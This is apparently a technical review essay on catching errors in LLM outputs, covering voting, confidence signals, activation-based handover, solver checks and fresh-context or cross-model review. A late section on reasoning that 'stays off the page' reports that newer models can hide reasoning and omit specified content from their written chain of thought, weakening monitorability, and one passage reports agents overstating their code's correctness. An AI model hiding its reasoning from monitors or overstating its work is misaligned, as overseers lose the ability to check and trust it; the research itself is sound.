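Differences in grading may explain part of the gap. Althoubi required the final answer to match exactly, whereas Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as right if enough of its wording overlapped with the reference answer. An arithmetic solution with the wrong number could pass the overlap test if the rest of its wording matched, so Althoubi's figures are better evidence about mathematics.

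Disagreement between a model's answers can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. When Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma for Walter Matthau's first film, it consistently answered *The Gangster*, but the correct answer was *The Kentuckian*. Rewording the question can expose some hidden uncertainty. Using five paraphrases instead of five samples of the same prompt raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.636 to 0.761 for Gemma but lowered it slightly for Llama.

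In a system that votes until one answer has a sufficient lead, needing many votes is another warning sign. It is strong evidence that the step is unusually difficult for the model, and the number of votes takes no extra work to record. Suppose the lead must be three votes and there is only one rival answer. A step that the model gets right 99.9% of the time will need more than five votes about nine times in a million, whereas a step it gets right only 60% of the time will need more than five about half the time.

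A slow vote is weaker evidence that the final decision is wrong. In MAKER's run, every slow vote settled on the right move, including the slowest, on step 10,241. A fast vote can also be wrong, because a step on which the model nearly always makes the same mistake will finish as quickly as an easy one.

### Token probabilities

A system can average the log-probabilities of the tokens in a response, or compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token at each position. If the model gives one digit a 95% probability and another 5%, the entropy is 0.20, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Neither calculation requires extra calls, but the provider has to release the probabilities. According to *SELFDOUBT*, a paper on detecting errors in reasoning models, commercial reasoning services don't release these probabilities for the reasoning tokens.

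The probabilities of the final answer's tokens can mislead when used alone. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, a higher probability on the answer tokens counted in favor of the answer with reasoning switched off (a weight of +0.129) but against it with reasoning switched on (−0.176). In the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative in both modes, though much closer to zero with reasoning off.

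Althoubi's explanation is that the model commits to an answer during the reasoning, so the probability of the answer token reflects how firmly it has committed. This may have happened in one of the wrong responses to step 10,241. The reasoning concluded that only disk 13 could move, so the model only had to copy "13" into the answer line, presumably with a probability close to 1.

Averaging entropy over the whole response avoids some of this problem because it includes the point where the reasoning went wrong. In Braun and colleagues' comparison, average entropy did nearly as well as drawing ten answers, with a fraction of the computation. It is a reasonable signal to try first when the model's probabilities are available.

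### Stated confidence

A system can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, either in the same response or in a second call. This works with any model and takes little extra compute. It does well on some short factual questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the confidence that models stated with their answers to trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model. However, each model answered only 99 questions, and DeepSeek got about nine wrong, so its AUROC depends on very few errors.

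The results were much worse for programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks that typically required changes to several files. Another copy of the same model then inspected the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
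|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROCs are harder to correct than overconfidence, because they mean that the models gave good and bad code nearly the same estimates. If every estimate were simply 40 points too high, a developer could subtract 40 or move the threshold for a flag. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to look for bugs first, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for correct code and 12 for faulty code. This reduced its overconfidence but did not help distinguish correct code from faulty code. The other two models lowered their estimates more for faulty code, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

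Asking models for confidence estimates during a task did little to help detect failures. Kaddour and colleagues requested estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A system that escalated tasks whenever confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted many successful runs.

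*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a similar weakness in data analysis. In its experiment, a supervising model estimated how often repeating an analysis with slightly different but reasonable choices would produce a more positive conclusion. The estimates correlated only moderately with the results of actual repeats (0.34, where 1 is perfect), and hardly at all when the data contained no real effect (0.18). Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 out of 100.

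A model may be able to detect whether it recalls a fact, but whether a software change is correct depends on how the code behaves when it runs. Small subtasks might be more like trivia questions in this respect, but none of these studies tested that. Where stated confidence is available, combining it with length seems worthwhile. Devic and colleagues rescaled both measures to the same spread and added them. For their larger models, the sum did better than either measure alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

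### LEASH: comparing activations with past failures

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They may contain information about likely failure that doesn't appear in the output, but developers can read them only if they run the model on their own machines or the provider exposes them. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to decide when to switch a task from a small, open-weight model to a stronger commercial one. Its agents operate a computer from screenshots, for example to edit a document or change a setting. A separate manager, which also runs on the stronger model, divides each task into subgoals and checks whether the agent has reached them.

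LEASH first builds a record of the small model's successes and failures. The small model attempts 99 reference tasks with the manager's guidance but without handing any of them over, and LEASH saves the model's final-layer activations at the end of each task prompt and each action. It labels each prompt "pass" or "fail" according to the task's outcome. Each action inherits the outcome of its subgoal, as judged by the manager, or that of the whole task if the subgoal has no clear result, so an action labeled "fail" is not necessarily a mistake.

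To score a new prompt or action with activations $h$, the system compares its distance from the average success with its distance from the average failure:

$$u(h) = d_{\text{pass}}^2(h) - d_{\text{fail}}^2(h).$$

The score uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from an average, relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose a single activation averages 0 for successes and 2 for failures, with a spread of 1. The score is the squared distance from the success average minus the squared distance from the failure average, so a new value of 1.5 scores $1.5^2 - 0.5^2 = 2$. A positive score means the value is closer to the failures. A value of 0.5 scores −2, so it is closer to the successes. The real calculation covers all the activations in the layer and accounts for how they vary together.

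If successes and failures both follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, half the score is exactly the amount to add to the logarithm of the odds of failure. For an agent that fails half its tasks, a score of 2 raises the probability of failure to 73%. LEASH doesn't rely on this relationship because it uses the scores only to rank prompts and actions.

Wang and colleagues set the thresholds so that the system hands over 25% of tasks at the start and 50% in total. The first threshold is therefore the prompt score that a quarter of the reference tasks exceed. To reach 50%, the system must hand over a third of the remaining tasks while they are in progress, since $(0.50-0.25)/(1-0.25) = 1/3$.

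LEASH sets this second threshold so that the highest action score exceeds it in a third of the remaining reference tasks. Setting it so that a third of individual actions exceed it would hand over far too many tasks. If each action had an independent one-in-three chance of exceeding the threshold, 98% of ten-action tasks would have at least one action that did.

Wang and colleagues always scored a reference task with a version of the formula fitted to other tasks. An early check that put actions from the same task in both the fitting and test sets gave an AUROC of 0.997. Actions in one task share much of their context and often their label, so the formula could score well by identifying the task instead of predicting failure. Tests of a signal on the steps of a divided task likewise need to keep all of that task's steps in either the fitting set or the test set.

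After a handover, the strong model finishes the task, but every three steps the small model also generates an action, which the system scores and never carries out. If the score is higher than 90% of those in the reference record, the system discards the strong model's pending action and has the model reconsider with more reasoning effort.

The team tested LEASH on 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents, with Claude Opus 5 as the strong model. For comparison, they handed over nearly the same share of tasks at random.

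| Small model | Success alone | With random handover | With LEASH | Tasks handed over by LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 64% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 51% |

LEASH beat random handover by 6.55 to 11.94 percentage points. With Qwen3.5, it matched the success rate of Opus working alone (72.9%) and cost $0.41 per task instead of $0.51. The share of tasks handed over ranged from 43% to 64%, against a target of 50%.

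These gains are surprisingly large given how weak the signal is. Wang and colleagues compared the activation score with other measures on two of the four models. During a task, it reached only 0.609 for Nemotron and 0.575 for Qwen3.8, though the best measures based on token probabilities were lower, at 0.488 and 0.540. At the start of a task, the activation score was higher for Nemotron (0.749 against 0.575), but token probabilities did better for Qwen3.8 (0.671 against 0.600).

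A weak signal is still useful here because a false alarm uses only some extra computing, and the budget allows about half of all tasks to go to the stronger model anyway. The checks after handover may also have contributed to the gain, since success with Qwen3.5 was 73.7% with them and 67.9% without. They can't explain all of that difference, though, because the version with checks also did better on handed-over tasks where the score never triggered a reconsideration (74.5% against 69.3%). Without the checks, using only the second threshold gave 71.7%, higher than the 67.9% from using both. The difference is about ten tasks and could be chance, but it doesn't support adding the first threshold.

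The score also estimates only whether the small model will fail, not whether the stronger model will succeed. On a task that neither model can do, LEASH therefore calls the stronger model without any benefit.

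## How well can a program or a second model check one subtask?

Length and disagreement only hint that an answer is wrong. A checker can also judge the answer's content by running a program on it or asking a model to review it. A program applies its rule consistently, but someone has to define a right answer beforehand. A model can review an answer without such a rule, but it makes mistakes, including some of the same ones as the model that wrote the answer.

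### What a passed check guarantees

The bookkeeper's program accepted the wrong courier invoice because that invoice met every rule in the program. Other kinds of program have comparable gaps.

| Check | What a pass establishes | An error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Type or format | The answer has the required form | A valid entry number for the wrong supplier |
| Range | The value lies within set limits | A date that is wrong by two days when the limit is seven |
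| Conservation rule | The totals agree | Two mistakes that cancel out |
| Recalculation | The arithmetic follows from the inputs | Correctly computed tax on a sale that is exempt |
| Tests | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | A bug that appears only on other inputs |
| Formal solver | The stated property holds in every case the statement covers | A requirement missing from the statement |

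A conservation rule requires some quantity to stay the same. If a subtask divides a £300 invoice among several budgets, the parts must add up to £300. Checking the total catches a lost or mistyped amount, but not £100 of stationery charged to the travel budget.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) classifies checks by where their standard comes from and what a pass guarantees. Many checks confirm that a proposed answer is right without showing that nothing is missing. For example, if a subtask is to list every unpaid invoice, a program that only confirms that each listed invoice is unpaid would accept a list that omits half of the unpaid invoices.

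A good checker can also fail if the task is divided badly. Yin describes a checker that passed all 42 of its test cases but failed in use because the LLM gave it the wrong subproblems and it never received the final answer.

Programs also raise false alarms. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) compares low-compute checks on reasoning to checksums, the short codes that reveal whether data changed during transmission. A check that ignores context can reject a claim that holds only under the problem's assumptions. For example, $\sqrt{x^2}=x$ is false in general but true if the problem says that $x$ is positive.

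### When a solver decides

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a widely used language for such proofs. According to its reference manual, a theorem whose proof Lean accepts follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports, but this is meaningful only if the formal statement matches what people intended.

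In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the three papers OpenAI later retracted over a sign error had no Lean code. It still recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code.

A Lean proof may also follow a different argument from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof of a result about fluid equations with its Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. Lean still establishes the theorem as stated in the code. But if one subtask is to write an argument and the next is to translate it into Lean, a pass on the second doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

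*SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check both the division of a task and its parts. The system tries to prove that a chip design doesn't leak secrets, for example that an encryption key has no effect on how long a calculation takes. The solver compares two copies of the circuit with the same public inputs but different secrets, and tries to prove that their visible outputs always match. On realistic designs, this can take hours.

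A model, Claude Opus 4.7, proposes how to make the proof easier. It may replace a complicated component with a short law about the component's inputs and outputs. The solver then has to prove two things:

1. The real component always obeys the law.
2. The circuit leaks nothing when a stand-in that can do anything the law permits takes the component's place.

The stand-in can do everything the real component can, so the two proofs together establish the original claim. If the model proposes a false law, the first proof fails. If the law is true but too weak, the second proof may fail even though the chip is safe. Bad proposals can therefore waste time but can't produce a false acceptance. The model can also propose facts that relate the two copies, for example that their counters always agree, and the solver must prove these along with the original claim.

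Dai and colleagues also test the checks themselves. The model writes a deliberately leaky circuit and, if the method uses a law, a deliberately false law. The solver must find a counterexample to each. If it can't, something is wrong with the setup, and a pass on the real design would mean little. The bookkeeper could similarly give the matching program a few wrong matches to see whether it rejects them.

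The method worked on all nine designs in the main test. Solver time for one design fell from 1,224 seconds to about 2 seconds, and two proofs that had not finished in 12 hours finished in under a minute. In a separate trial with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, the solver accepted six of nine first proposals. It accepted all nine once the model could use the reasons for rejection to revise them.

People still have to specify which data is secret, which outputs an attacker can see, and what the proof may assume. The solver would not detect a leak through an output that nobody listed. Most subtasks in ordinary work lack a specification this exact, and writing one is error-prone. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) tested checkers on the mistakes LLMs make when they turn a planning problem into equations for a solver. The better of its two checkers caught 95% of errors in the variables and 94% in the goal, but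 only 79% in the constraints. If the equations for a delivery plan omit the trucks' weight limit, even a solver that works correctly could return a plan that overloads them.

### Why the reviewer should not see the author's work in progress

When nobody can write a program to check a subtask, one alternative is to ask the model to check its own answer. The model may repeat its mistake if it does this in the same conversation, because the draft and the reasoning behind it are still in its context.

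The position of the answer in the conversation also matters. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own previous output, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's output}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

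A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own output has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the mistake but did not do so unprompted.

Those errors were planted, however. When Tsui moved errors that models had made themselves into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model can therefore catch some of its own mistakes in a fresh context, but it may not know enough to recognize the others.

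*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when models rated the correctness of their own code. In a new context, the ratings separated working from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one response. In these two settings, ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code, and giving models more room to reason did not consistently help. Simply stating that the same model had written the code did not cause the bias, which suggests that a separate call matters more than how the prompt describes the author.

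Kaddour and colleagues also used a separate copy of the model to review code, and their best AUROC was 0.58, so the 0.99 is not typical of code review.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of isolated checking in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. In their method, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and revises the draft. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model would ask where she was born, answer "Chicago", and remove her from the list.

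The team varied what the model had in its context while it answered the questions. In the joint version, a single prompt contained the draft, the questions and the answers. The two-step version answered the questions in a separate prompt without the draft, and the factored version gave each question its own prompt. All versions used Llama 65B, with no search engine or other tool.

| Method | Correct share of listed names | Correct share on harder lists | Factual score for biographies |
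|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not reported |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factored, with a separate comparison against the draft | not reported | not reported | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft improved every result. Separating the questions as well made little further difference on the lists. The large gain on biographies came from an extra call that compared each answer with the draft, so the system also needs an explicit step to find contradictions.

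Dhuliawala and colleagues report that only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, whereas the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. The check is useful because recalling one person's birthplace is easier than listing people born in a city. The wording of the questions also mattered. On the harder lists, 22% of names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions, and in some examples the model tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained.

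The two-step version of the method cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

### A second review in a fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested fresh-context review on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

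The table gives precision and recall for the planted errors, and F1, a score that is high only when both are high.

| Reviewer's context | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

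When Song averaged the three runs, the fresh session still beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but its advantages over the other two conditions did not hold up. The fresh session came first only in the first run, where its F1 was 37.2%, and it scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. In a first version of the paper, Song had claimed that the fresh session beat all three other conditions and that the ranking was the same in every run.

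Song also excluded one run of the first review in the original session. In that run, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's real output. With that run included, all three advantages would have been statistically significant.

Even the surviving result may not be due to context alone. Reviews in the original session were in Korean, like the artifacts, while the fresh-session reviews were mostly in English. The prompt for the second review also included an instruction to focus on parts the model had not mentioned before. A model that followed it might leave out errors it had already found, which would lower its score. The experiment supports using a fresh session when a system will run another review anyway, but it doesn't show that a fresh session beats a single review in the original one.

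All four conditions missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The reviewers had to search a whole file for several problems, which may be harder than judging one short answer. The scores understate precision, because a real defect that Song had not planted counted as a false alarm.

### A reviewer from another family

A fresh session removes the author's reasoning from the context, but the reviewer still has the same training and the same gaps in knowledge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models as authors and reviewers of answers to nine sets of problems. They measured a reviewer's value by its verifier gain:

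$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}.$$

Suppose 70% of answers are right, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 84% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 14 percentage points. If the reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers but also 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only about 3 points.

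Review helped least when models checked their own answers and most when the reviewer came from a different family than the model that wrote the answer. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted, since similar models tend to mistake the same wrong answers for correct ones. Stronger models were better at reviewing other families' work but no better at improving their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because stronger models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

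In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers from other companies on the same 30 artifacts. The best of them, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 32.3%, not significantly above the 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session. The difference was larger for pairs of reviews. One review by each model found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). Both models found only 35 of the 85 errors.

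Part of this gain probably comes from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 artifacts with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

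The second model also adds false alarms. The cross-model reviews averaged about 3.8 false alarms each, compared with 3.1 for a fresh Claude review, though some of these may again have been real defects. By Song's keyword-based count, 9.4% of the cross-model false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, mostly claims that a tool or feature did not exist when it did. The mixed pair found fewer than three planted errors per artifact, so a person reading both reports would see more false alarms than planted errors.

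Whether another model reviewed better than Claude depended on the type of work. On the tutorials, every cross-model condition scored higher than every Claude condition, with GPT-5.4 reaching an F1 of 42.1% against 24.5% for Claude in a fresh session. On code, Claude scored higher, at 40.7% against 37.2%. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% overall with the original request and 27.0% without it, no better than Claude's first review in the original session. A small second model may therefore contribute little even if it comes from another family.

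Song also compared pairs of reviews using published results for older models on another benchmark. The mixed pair caught only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews by the model that wrote them, a difference that could be due to chance.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, reviewers helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes far less work than solving one. But checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so a second model that lacks the fact can't help much.

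## What can be detected within a single long call?

Researchers have built many detectors for single responses, although Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting a task allows a form of error detection that is "not possible with a single large call". Some detectors generate the whole answer several times and compare the versions, some review the written reasoning afterwards, and others look for errors while the model is still writing.

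### Do the whole answers agree?

The best-known way to compare whole answers is semantic entropy, the entropy of repeated answers grouped by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to catch confabulations, which are wrong claims that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered KRAS G12D.

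The system treats two answers as having the same meaning if a language model finds that each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore belong to one group, even though their wording differs. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The grouping can be too strict. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the system treated them as disagreeing and raised a false alarm.

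Those answers averaged only 96 characters. A long response contains many claims, and two versions may agree on some and differ on others. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help much, because one attempt might describe a person's family and the next their profession. For biographies of about 440 characters, Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split the finished text into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The system generated three new answers to each question and measured how well they agreed with one another and with the claim.

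This worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it amounts to dividing the task after the fact. A report with 100 claims would need at least 300 new answers, and the system would find the first bad claim only after the model had written the whole report.

Later methods change how answers are matched or how far the result is trusted. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) treats two answers as equivalent if they share more than half of the names that appear in either, give numbers within 1% of each other, and describe changes in the same direction. Loose matching lets longer answers agree but hides small errors. Under the 1% rule, the bookkeeper's £84.50 and £84.00 would count as the same amount. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes semantic entropy as unreliable by itself, because small changes to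 a model can shift the probabilities of its answers, and adjusts the confidence in each verdict accordingly.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that the results depended heavily on the task and the model. Detectors that read a model's internal activations got the highest scores but did not reliably beat the others. Gathering the evidence often took up most of the resources needed for detection. The study labelled only whole responses as right or wrong, partly because smaller units were hard to define consistently across summaries, code and other kinds of work.

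Long responses create another difficulty for these detectors because false claims tend to come in runs. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked individual claims in long factual answers. A false claim made the next one more likely to be false, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The effect held in responses that mixed true and false claims, so differences in topic difficulty don't fully explain it.

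Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and the later ones were nearly four times as numerous. Once a false premise is in the context, a model may keep drawing the same false conclusions from it, so resampling them reveals little disagreement.

### Where did the reasoning go wrong?

When a model writes out its working, a reviewer can check that working as well as the final answer. The reviewer can read the whole chain at once, or check in order whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The first step that fails this check is not always where the error began.

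*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of reasoning about a ten-year-old boy with recent diabetes. Step 2 committed to an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 looked sound because they correctly described parts of the immune response in type 1 diabetes. The error became obvious only at step 5, which mentioned "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A step-by-step checker blamed step 5, but correcting that step would have left the unsupported claim in place.

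The team's method, PRO, has a model judge whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it supports the next one. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, PRO breaks that part of the reasoning into smaller steps and checks it again. If a problem remains, PRO lists up to five steps that might have caused it, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. The model then uses these results to choose the most likely origin.

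The table averages the results over four models. The mathematics set has 400 solutions to school problems, in which people marked the first error. The medical set has 450 chains, half of them with a planted error. A method gets credit for a faulty chain only if it identifies the exact step that is wrong.

| Method | Maths: origin found | Maths: sound chains accepted | Medicine: origin found | Medicine: sound chains accepted |
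|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once | 65% | 91% | 25% | 78% |
| Forward, piece by piece | 72% | 95% | 26% | 77% |
| PRO | 74% | 93% | 37% | 70% |

In mathematics, PRO found 68–81% of origins, depending on the model, only slightly more than the forward check. In medicine it found 27–42%, and its gain over the forward check was larger. But PRO also rejected more sound medical chains, including just over half of them with DeepSeek-V3.2, so part of the gain may come from flagging more steps in general.

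Both methods did worse on longer chains. As the depth of a number puzzle rose from two levels to eight, PRO's score fell from 98% to 57% and the forward check's fell from 99% to 47%.

These figures understate how often the methods detect that something is wrong, because a flag on the wrong step counts as a failure. Flagging any step is enough if the system will discard the whole response, but keeping the sound part and continuing from there requires knowing exactly where the error began. Separate calls don't remove the difficulty of locating an error either. The bookkeeper's wrong courier match came to light a week after the program had accepted it.

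### Checking while the model writes

A check during generation can stop an error before the model builds much on it. *Catch It Where It Happens* describes a program that does this for equations:

1. After each new chunk of text, the program looks for completed equations. It splits a chain such as $a=b=c$ into $a=b$ and $b=c$.
2. It skips definitions, trivial statements, and equations whose two sides contain different symbols. This excludes $x^2+2x+1=0$, for example, which is a condition to solve and not a claim that both sides are always equal.
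3. It substitutes sample numbers for the symbols and compares the two sides, while the model continues to write.
4. If the sides differ, it deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a comment that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and may give the two conflicting values. The model then carries on from the comment.

The program leaves the faulty line in the context so that the comment can refer to it, but doesn't supply the right answer. It intervenes at most three times per question. Each check takes 22–25 milliseconds on a CPU and needs no model call. Interventions come so soon after the error that the average deletion was only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens, depending on the model. Responses grew by 6–7%, mainly because the model reworked the faulty steps.

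The researchers tested three open-weight models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Right without checks | Right with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

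Accuracy among unflagged answers hardly changed, which suggests that the interruptions caused the gains. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the improvement came from problems the model had solved in one to three of four other attempts. The check adds no knowledge, so it helps mostly on problems the model can already solve but often gets wrong.

Most wrong answers still went uncorrected. The checker found a faulty equation in only 22–72% of them, depending on the model, and when it did, interrupting the model led to a right answer in 21–51% of cases. The checker judges each equation separately, so it can't detect a misread question, a poor strategy, a mistake in prose, or a correct calculation from a false premise.

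The checker's flags also don't reliably indicate a wrong final answer. When Qwen3-30B ran without interruptions, 38% of its answers were wrong, but the checker found a faulty equation in more than half of all its answers. Even if the checker flagged 72% of the wrong answers, about half of the answers it flagged were right. Some of those flags probably marked real errors that the model later corrected.

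Most writing contains few equations, so other monitors use token probabilities or activations. Token probabilities give only a brief warning. In Chakrabarti's experiments, a model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at the first false claim but halved within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve.

Chakrabarti also used the stronger model to intervene. Where the two models disagreed strongly, the system reduced the probability of the tokens with the most unusual disagreement, and false claims in the rest of the response fell by 35–74%. However, the stronger model had to process every token, so anyone able to run this system could have the stronger model write the answer instead. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about how errors spread than as a practical safeguard.

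*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies detectors that read activations at every token. Max-pooling scores a response by its most suspicious part, so a thousand ordinary tokens can't average out a bad one. But a longer response has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of 1,000 tokens independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering one, the detector would flag 63% of sound responses. False alarms also add up across separate calls, but each one affects only a single subtask.

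### Reasoning that stays off the page

A reviewer can check only the reasoning that a model writes down, and newer models need to write less of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

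One of the tests measured how difficult a maths problem models could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider set of tasks, put the figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour.

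The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps as their basic ability to predict text improves, and that later training can make them better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

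If a model works through twenty lines of algebra internally and writes only the result, the equation checker has nothing to check and PRO has no steps to compare. Sampling the whole answer again still works, as do monitors that read activations.

Separate calls limit how much of the work can stay hidden. Each call receives only text, so any intermediate result it needs from an earlier call has to appear in that text, where a checker can read it. A developer can ask for the same intermediate results within a single call, but the model may write down plausible ones and reach its answer in some other way. The reasoning inside each subtask may still be invisible, so separate calls have less of an advantage as subtasks get larger.

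### Does detection require separate calls?

Meyerson and colleagues' claim is too strong as worded, because the equation checker detects errors inside a single response and cuts the response back by a few tokens instead of discarding it. A system could also copy MAKER's length flag by having the model number its steps, then counting the tokens in each one.

Their argument about efficiency is stronger. Suppose a model gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and a perfect checker examines only the finished response. About 63% of responses fail, and in those an average of 41 correct steps come before the first error. If the system discards every faulty response, it generates about 273 steps for each fully correct one. Checking each step separately and repeating only the failed ones would take about 101. Cutting a long response off just before the error and continuing from there would avoid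 most of the extra steps, but only if the system knows where the error began. If it restarts from step 5 when the mistake is in step 2, the new attempt still contains the mistake.

Voting is the part of MAKER that an uninterrupted response can't reproduce, because long answers rarely match. A system could pause the model after every step and sample the next step several times from the same text. That would allow a vote, but each sample would in effect be a separate call with the whole history attached. Voting therefore requires separate calls almost by definition, but it is still uncertain whether removing the history helps.

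Meyerson and colleagues' evidence about long calls comes from earlier experiments in which models wrote out all the moves with no program checking them along the way. It doesn't show how much further a long call could get if a program checked each move and cut the response back at the first illegal one.

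## Does checking the parts catch more errors than checking the whole?

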